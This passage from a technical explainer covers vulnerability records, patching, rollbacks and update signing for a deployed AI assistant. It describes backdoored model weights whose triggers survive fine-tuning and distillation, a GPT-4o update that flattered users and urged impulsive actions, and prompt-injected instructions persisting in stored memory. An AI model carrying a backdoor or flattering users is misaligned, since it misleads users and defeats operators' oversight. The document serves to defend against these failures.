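| OSV's copy of the CVE record | Match | No match | No match |
| GitHub's record before its review | No match | No match | No match |
| GitHub's record after its review | Match | Match | No match |

All three versions came out before Ray had a token login, so they all have the problem.

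On November 26, 2025, VulnCheck published its advisory on Ray 2.52.0's optional login as the second record, CVE-2025-34351. *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), shows that the record was rejected less than six days later. The stated reasons were that it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and that it conflicted with the older, disputed record. NVD keeps rejected records but leaves them out of its default search results. GitLab's advisory database still showed the original warning in May 2026.

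Ray 2.52.0 did not change during those six days. If the firm had copied the verdict automatically, it would have blocked this version in November and then, depending on which database it used, either allowed it again in December or kept blocking it for months.

The rejection is reasonable, because if every program that trusts its network counted as vulnerable, scanners would produce so many warnings that operators would stop reading them. But operators also use these databases to find out what attackers are exploiting, and attackers were exploiting Ray's open job interface. Without settling the disagreement, the firm can treat Anyscale's position as a "not affected" statement that holds only if the cluster is on a strictly controlled network. It can test that condition by trying to reach Ray's ports from outside the network, and withdraw the statement if it can reach them.

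Nobody disputed the third record, CVE-2025-62593, which covers the flaw that let a malicious web page send commands to Ray, but the flaw became more urgent. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) includes CISA's assessment from November 28, 2025, when CISA knew only of a proof of concept. By August 2026, CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, and federal agencies had to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The fix had been available for almost nine months by then, so an operator who updated Ray every three months would already have had it.

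A flaw's absence from CISA's list is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. In MITRE's record for the missing login, a CISA assessment from March 29, 2024 also rated exploitation as a proof of concept, although Oligo reported hundreds of compromised clusters that same month.

### Shut down, replace or wait

Once the firm knows that a flaw applies, it has to decide how fast to act. A directive that CISA (2026) issued to federal agencies in June bases the urgency of a fix on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. Agencies may put off fixing lower-risk flaws. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, makes its own matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026.

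Suppose the flaw in release 8's serving image lets an outsider run code on any of the forty servers, and a repaired image has passed its tests and approvals. Installing the repaired image takes a server out of service for ten minutes. Each server normally handles 12.5 requests a second and can handle at most 15, so the firm needs 34 servers to carry its full load and can spare six.

The firm could stop all forty servers at once, replace them in batches, or merely refuse to start the old image again. If it replaces n servers in equal batches of m, and each batch takes r minutes, the total exposure is

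E = nr(n/m − 1)/2,

because each batch keeps running the old image until the batches before it are done. For batches of five, E is 1,400 server-minutes, or about 23 server-hours. For the third option, assume that each server restarts once every 30 days and that the restarts are evenly spread.

| Response | Capacity lost | Requests unanswered | Longest exposure of any server | Total exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
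| Stop and replace all forty | 100% for 10 minutes | 300,000 | None | None |
| Replace five at a time | 12.5% for 80 minutes | None | 70 minutes | 23 server-hours |
| Block new starts of the old image | Almost none | None | 30 days | 14,400 server-hours |

The first two responses each take every server out of service for ten minutes. Replacing servers in batches leaves no requests unanswered because the remaining 35 servers can handle 525 requests a second. Larger batches are a poor compromise. If the firm replaced twenty servers at a time, it would fail to answer 240,000 requests, almost as many as in a full shutdown, and would still have some exposure.

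The right choice depends on how active the attackers are. If they break into an exposed server once every 10,000 server-hours, the firm can expect 0.002 break-ins while it replaces servers in batches and 1.4 if it only blocks new starts. If they target the firm directly and succeed once every 100 server-hours, even replacing servers in batches carries about a one-in-five chance of a break-in. A shutdown might then be justified, even though it would leave 300,000 requests unanswered, particularly if the assistant can reach customers' records.

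These figures change if nobody has repaired the image yet. A shutdown would last until someone did. Blocking new starts would also gradually shrink the fleet, because a server that went down for a restart could not come back. With one restart every 18 hours, the fleet would drop below 34 servers after a little over five days. The firm might be able to switch off the faulty feature, have the gateway reject the malicious requests, or return to an earlier release that lacks the flaw.

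Patching an image also doesn't stop an intruder who has already stolen a password. In some cases, CISA's directive requires agencies to check whether anyone broke in before they applied the patch.

The firm could turn all this into a standing rule:

| What the firm knows | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A flaw matches a component, but nobody has judged whether it applies | Warn the security officer |
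| The flaw applies, with no known attacks | Block new starts of the old image once a repaired one is ready |
| The flaw applies, and attackers are using it elsewhere | Replace the servers in batches immediately |
| Attackers can reach the flaw, and the firm cannot block them | Stop every affected server |

Software can safely send the warnings and, once a repaired image exists, block new servers from starting on the old one. A person should decide whether to shut down servers that are already running, because a false entry in the vulnerability record could otherwise take the whole assistant offline. The firm could let the security officer shut down up to six servers alone, since the fleet can spare that many, and require a second person's approval for more.

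### Flaws in the weights

The matching process almost never catches flaws in a model's weights, because they usually have no advisory. A flaw in a library is in particular lines of code, affects known versions and can be fixed with a patch. A backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, is spread across billions of weights, and the publisher may not know it is there.

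Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it either. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10 million, the firm's fleet will receive it about four times a day, but a test with 10,000 random prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even training meant to remove bad behaviour. In another experiment, a planted backdoor passed from one model to a second model trained on its outputs (distillation). They caution that not every trait survives every change, but the results mean that renaming a model and training it further does not make it independent of its parent.

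The firm therefore has to write its own advisories for weights. CycloneDX and SPDX allow an entry with a private identifier, which the firm can tie to the digest of the affected weights. If the base model has a backdoor, the entry has to cover all fifty department versions. A second person should reproduce the behaviour before the security officer blocks all fifty assistants. There will probably be no patch, so the firm would have to change the base model, and could switch off the assistants' tools until then.

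### Tracing a flaw to related models

The firm's own records link its adapters to their base model, but they may not show where a downloaded model came from. Cisco notes that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that incident responders who don't know a model's lineage cannot tell whether a problem began in the model, its parent or later fine-tuning.

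Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, checks whether two models share an origin, or compares one model with a database of about 150 known base models. It first compares the models' configuration files, which describe their architecture. If these are inconclusive, it examines the weights, comparing how the models' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) relate to one another and how large they are. It also compares the overall size of the weights in each layer, a sample of the weights, and the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning. The kit combines these five measures into a score from 0 to 1.

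Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it classified 107 (96.4%) correctly. The four errors all involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Those would all be related pairs, so the kit probably found 51 of the 55 related pairs (93%) and made no false matches. With only 56 unrelated pairs tested, the false-match rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the formula used earlier for clean test results. Checking a model against 150 base models could therefore produce up to eight false matches, although the kit lowers that risk by first setting aside models of very different sizes.

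Its accuracy on unfamiliar models may well be lower because, according to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the developers used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each of the five measures should count. The first stage is also a weak point, because it reports a "Confirmed Match" when two architectures match closely enough, whatever the weights look like. Yet Cisco says that many model families share identical architectures and that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights. The firm should therefore also check the weight comparison before acting on a match.

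Chang and colleagues tried the weight comparison on a harder problem, using 22 NVIDIA Nemotron models documented as descendants of Alibaba's Qwen. For each one, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. On average, about three of the 15 were Qwen models, compared with just under two expected by chance. For six Nemotron models descended from Meta's Llama, none of the 15 were Qwen models. A separate method that compares models' behaviour also placed the Qwen descendants closer to Qwen than the Llama descendants. Traces of a parent model can therefore remain after another company retrains and renames it, but three neighbours out of 15 would not be enough to identify the parent.

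Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, since it can also come from shared training data or a shared teacher model. Even a model proven to derive from another may not have inherited a particular flaw. If someone finds a trigger in a base model, the firm can try it on every model with a high similarity score and stop those that respond. A model that doesn't respond might still react to a slightly different trigger, so the firm could keep it running without tools during further testing.

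## Does a rollback restore a safe state?

When release 8 causes problems, going back to release 7 is usually the quickest remedy, because the firm has already tested it and knows how it behaves in service. But the firm gets that behaviour back only if it restores all ten parts of the release together. Researchers may also have found flaws in release 7 since it last ran, and a rollback does not undo what release 8 has already done.

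### Old weights behind a new filter

Engineers often think of a rollback as reloading the old weights. Suppose the firm trained release 8 to refuse most dangerous requests without help, and therefore raised its safety classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to avoid blocking harmless ones. In the earlier example of this change, the classifier let through 216 dangerous requests a day at 0.5 and 1,728 at 0.9. If release 7's model refuses 20% of the dangerous requests that reach it and release 8's refuses 90%, the fleet gives this many harmful answers a day:

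| | Threshold 0.5 (release 7) | Threshold 0.9 (release 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release 7's weights | 173 | 1,382 |
| Release 8's weights | 22 | 173 |

The two complete releases are equally safe. An engineer who restores the old weights but forgets to restore the old threshold gets eight times as many harmful answers as either release produces, even though the old weights and the new threshold each passed testing in their own release.

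Prompt templates can fail in a similar way. If release 8 introduced a new marker for the start of the user's turn, release 7's tokenizer may split that marker into fragments of ordinary text. The old model was not trained to treat those fragments as the boundary between the firm's instructions and the user's words. Its answers might only get a little worse, or it might start treating users' text as instructions from the firm.

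With two versions of each of the ten parts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the firm has tested two of them.

Anthropic had a mismatch of this kind in April 2026. It added the length limit described earlier to Claude Code because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose, but the limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and hurt its results. A user who switched back to the older model would still have had the problem. Anthropic has since told its engineers to apply such changes only to the model they are meant for.

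OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, treats whole-release rollback as something an auditor can test. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, now at version 1.0, has three levels of requirements and recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. An April 2026 draft of its chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* puts rollback at level 2 and requires operators to restore the weights, configurations, adapters and safety models "atomically", meaning all together or not at all.

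Nobody can change forty servers at the same instant, so the rule has to apply to each request, which one release must handle from start to finish. The firm can keep each release in its own folder and let a server rejoin the fleet only after it has loaded and checked every part of the release. If the safety classifier runs in the gateway, the gateway needs both versions of the classifier during the change and has to use the one that matches the release on the server it picks.

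Servers also save intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. The firm has to discard results computed with release 8's weights because they could corrupt release 7's answers. OWASP's draft chapter requires separate caches, session data and search indexes for two versions that run side by side.

Operators first have to know which parts belong together. *Model rollback*, a procedure from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, tags each registered model with the identifier of a commit, a saved state of the code repository. That commit should contain the model's training code, software environment and settings. The tag helps only with parts that engineers keep in the repository, so a rollback would not undo changes to a prompt that someone edits in a web console.

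### How many requests a bad release affects

The number of requests that a bad release handles is

N = λ × f × (t_detect + t_decide + t_restore).

λ is the number of requests a second, f is the share that goes to the new release, and the three times are how long the firm takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and restore the old release. At 500 requests a second and 60 minutes in total, release 8 would handle 1.8 million requests, or 36,000 if only 2% of the traffic went to it.

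The restoration time depends heavily on where the old release is. If the servers deleted release 7 after the update, they have to fetch forty copies of 140 GB. Over a shared link that carries 40 gigabits a second, the transfer takes

(40 × 140 × 8) / 40 = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. Working in batches doesn't shorten this, because all the servers share the link. Meanwhile the fleet could answer another 560,000 requests with release 8.

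A server with release 7 on its own disk could read the weights in 28 seconds at 5 GB a second. If the whole restart takes a minute, the firm can restart five servers at a time and restore the fleet in eight minutes without running short of capacity. The extra 140 GB of disk space per server costs little by comparison. A firm that rents its model from a provider can't keep its own copy, so it can go back only to versions the provider still offers.

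Faster restoration is of limited use if nobody notices the problem. Suppose the 60 minutes consist of 30 to detect the fault, 11 to decide and 19 to restore. Keeping release 7 on disk cuts the total to 49 minutes and the affected requests to about 1.5 million. An automatic trigger that detects the fault in five minutes and needs no decision would cut them to 390,000. (These figures are slightly high, because release 8's share of the traffic falls as servers go back.)

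OWASP's draft chapter calls for automatic triggers based on error rates, delays, alerts from safety filters or failed tool calls. It also calls for gradual rollouts, which limit the damage but slow down the trigger. Say the safety classifier normally flags one answer in 1,000 and release 8 doubles that rate. If release 8 gets 2% of the traffic, the firm would expect 72 flags in an hour instead of 36. A trigger set at 50 flags would almost certainly fire for release 8, but would have about a 2% chance of firing for a healthy release.

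At full traffic, the fleet would produce the same 36,000 answers in 72 seconds. So for a fault that software can count, a gradual rollout hardly changes how many bad answers the firm serves before it notices. It reduces the number served afterwards, while people decide what to do and servers restart, and the reduction is largest for faults that take days to recognise.

### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

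OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that took days to recognise. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

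Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

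OpenAI did not publish the number of affected conversations. The example firm would give about 173 million answers in the four days from the end of the rollout to the end of the rollback. Triggers based on errors or delays would probably have missed the flattery, and one based on users' ratings might even have favoured the new version.

The emergency prompt was a sensible stopgap because OpenAI could change a prompt much faster than it could change the model. It also created another untested combination of prompt and weights. If the firm did the same, it would have to remove the emergency prompt when it restored the old weights, or release 7 would run with an instruction meant to correct release 8.

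OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

### Six changes at Anthropic

Anthropic's two accounts, from September 2025 and April 2026, cover six changes that made Claude worse for some users:

| Change | Began | Anthropic's remedy |
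| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | New routing logic, from September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26, 2025 | Rollback for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12, then new code |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | Return to a higher default on April 7 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Corrected code on April 10 |
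| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16, 2026 | Rollback on April 20 |

In the routing error, the previous state was also faulty. Rolling back the August 29 load-balancing change would probably have cut the share of affected requests from its 16% peak to about 0.8%, but the original error would have remained. The corrected routing reached all of Anthropic's own platform by September 16 and Amazon Bedrock by September 18. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, had already reported on September 12 that mitigations for every cause were in place.

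A small share of requests can also come from many users. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had a 2% chance of reaching the firm's release 8, a user who sent 20 requests would have a 33% chance of reaching it at least once. The firm can avoid this by assigning 2% of users, instead of 2% of requests, to the new release. Those users would encounter any fault more often, but the firm would know who they are.

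Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. The firm could find such connections more easily by logging each answer's release digest and sorting complaints by digest.

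The compiler bug shows that an old release can be safe by luck. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a worse bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. Rolling back to the old code could hide this bug again but not remove it. Anthropic therefore replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

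Problems were no easier to detect in 2026. Anthropic had chosen the lower reasoning effort because its tests showed much shorter delays for slightly less intelligent results. It reversed the decision 34 days later, after users said they preferred the better answers. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

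These accounts come from companies describing their own mistakes, and two companies are not a representative sample. In both cases, though, recognising the fault took the longest. Rolling back GPT-4o took a long time, about 24 hours, but people had already been using the new version for days.

### When the rollback is the attack

The preparations that make a rollback quick can also help an attacker. Suppose the firm moved to release 8 because release 7's serving image had a flaw that lets outsiders run code. Release 7 is still on every server's disk and its signatures are valid, so an attacker who can make the servers return to it can use the flaw. In *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz describe the same threat to small connected devices, where an attacker sends an old but valid update.

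The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates that dates from 2009, deals with this attack by separating the files from the signed records that describe them. Four roles sign the records, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs |
| --- | --- |
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets record |
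| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the newest snapshot record |

At the example firm, the release record would be a targets record. A server that checks for updates starts with the timestamp record, uses it to verify the snapshot record, and uses the snapshot record to verify the release record. It then compares the files with the digests in the release record.

Every record has a version number and an expiry date. The server keeps the newest records it has accepted and rejects any with lower version numbers, which stops an attacker from replaying an old one. The expiry date limits a freeze attack, in which someone hides new records so that the server stays on an old release. The snapshot record prevents attackers from combining records that were never current together, which helps keep the parts of a release matched.

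The timestamp key has to stay online because software constantly signs new statements with it. Someone who stole only that key could prolong a freeze until the snapshot record expired, but could not make servers accept different files. The other keys should stay offline, and the firm can require several people's signatures for each role.

Version numbers don't protect a server that has missed several updates. If a server has been off since release 5, its saved version numbers are out of date, so an attacker could pass off the records for release 6 as current. The server would reject them only if they had expired and its clock was right. Moran and colleagues warn that a device with a faulty clock may accept an old update as new.

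An attacker with enough stolen keys can also sign a record with a very high version number, so that servers reject the firm's later records as too old. If this happens to the timestamp or snapshot records, the firm can use the root role to issue new keys for those roles. The servers then delete their saved timestamp and snapshot records and accept lower version numbers again.

Programmers can get these checks wrong. According to Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, a Go implementation of The Update Framework handled rollback checks incorrectly for every role except root, so an attacker could force users onto older software. The firm should test its own servers by offering them an old record and confirming that they refuse it.

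### A new record for an old release

The firm can still roll back under these rules because the numbers belong to the records, not the files. Servers on release 8 hold record 8. To go back, the firm signs record 9, which lists the digests of release 7's parts. The servers accept it because 9 is higher than 8, but they would reject the original record 7. A rollback therefore needs a new signature from someone with the authority to order it, which an attacker with only old files cannot supply.

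If the approvers need ten minutes to wake up and sign a new record, release 8 answers another 300,000 requests in that time. They could instead sign record 9 when release 8 goes live, give it a short expiry date and leave it with the on-call operator. Anyone who stole the record could force a return to release 7 but could not start any other release. The next new release would then be record 10, whether or not the firm had used record 9. The firm also has to keep release 7's approval current for as long as release 7 is the fallback.

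A new signature doesn't help if an insider or a tired engineer signs a return to a release with a known flaw. Servers can prevent that rollback by enforcing a minimum allowed version. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, does this for firmware and keeps the minimum separate from the running version. In its example, a device running version 10 with a minimum of 7 can go back only to versions 7, 8 or 9.

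The firm could give each part of a release a security version and raise it only when it fixes a flaw that must not return. A server would then accept a new release record only if

valid signatures ∧ n > n_last ∧ t < t_exp ∧ (v_i ≥ m_i for every part i).

Here n is the number of the new record, n_last is the number of the last one accepted, t is the current time and t_exp is the expiry date. Part i has security version v_i, and m_i is the lowest version allowed for it. Suppose release 7's serving image has security version 3 and the repaired image has version 4:

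| Attempt, while the servers hold record 8 | Record number | Image version | Minimum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker replays release 7's original record | 7 | 3 | 3 | Rejected |
| The firm returns to release 7 before anyone finds the flaw | 9 | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
| An insider signs a return to release 7 after the firm raises the minimum | 9 | 3 | 4 | Rejected |
| The firm returns to release 7's other parts with the repaired image | 9 | 4 | 4 | Accepted |

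The last attempt uses a combination that has never served users, so the firm has to test and approve it like any other release. It should do this as soon as the vulnerability record shows that the flaw applies to release 7. If it waits until release 8 fails, it will have to choose between a flawed release and an untested one.

If the firm raises the minimum while release 8 is the only release that meets it, there is nothing to fall back on if release 8 fails. It may be better to block requests that could trigger the flaw, prepare the repaired fallback, and raise the minimum once that fallback is on every disk. As with the vulnerability record, the security officer could raise the minimum with a second person's approval.

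CHIPS Alliance stores the minimum in fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. This stops an attacker from lowering the minimum, but if it is set too high by mistake, recovery requires a new release at or above it. The firm could instead keep its minimum in a signed policy file, which two people could correct. An intruder with full control of a server could ignore that file, but could also run a flawed release without any record.

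### What a rollback cannot undo

Even a perfect rollback can't undo what the servers have already done. If release 8 is leaking data or misusing its tools, the firm should cut off the tools before starting the rollback. If one answer in 1,000 sends an email or changes a customer's record, leaving the tools on during an eight-minute rollback could allow up to 240 more such actions.

At level 3, for systems that need the most protection, OWASP's draft chapter requires an emergency shutdown that can disable the model, tools, document sources, database and service credentials, and connections to stored memory within a set time.

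A leaked secret still works after a rollback. If release 8 revealed a database password, release 7 probably uses the same one, and anyone who saw it can use it too. The firm has to replace the password and check for unexpected logins since the leak.

Staff need to deal with actions individually. If one answer in 1,000 led to an action, the 1.8 million answers from a bad hour would include 1,800 actions. If the firm logs each action with the digest of the release that produced it, staff can find them all, cancel orders and correct records, but they cannot undo the effect of an email a customer has already read. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. It believes the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning also made people reach those limits too quickly, and correcting the code did not restore that usage.

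Stored memory can carry a problem from one release to another. Many assistants save notes about a user for later conversations, and after a rollback, release 7 will read the notes that release 8 wrote. These may include instructions that an attacker planted through prompt injection. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The firm running the assistant could label each note with its release and hide notes written during the bad period until someone has checked them. Restoring the whole memory from a backup would be simpler but would delete anything users had asked the assistant to remember since the backup. Ratings from the bad period should stay out of training, or the next release may learn the behaviour the firm has just withdrawn.

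The firm cannot control data that has left its network. The gateway's logs may show what the assistant sent and where, which would let the firm warn the people affected and ask the recipient to delete the data. The firm usually cannot confirm that the recipient did so.
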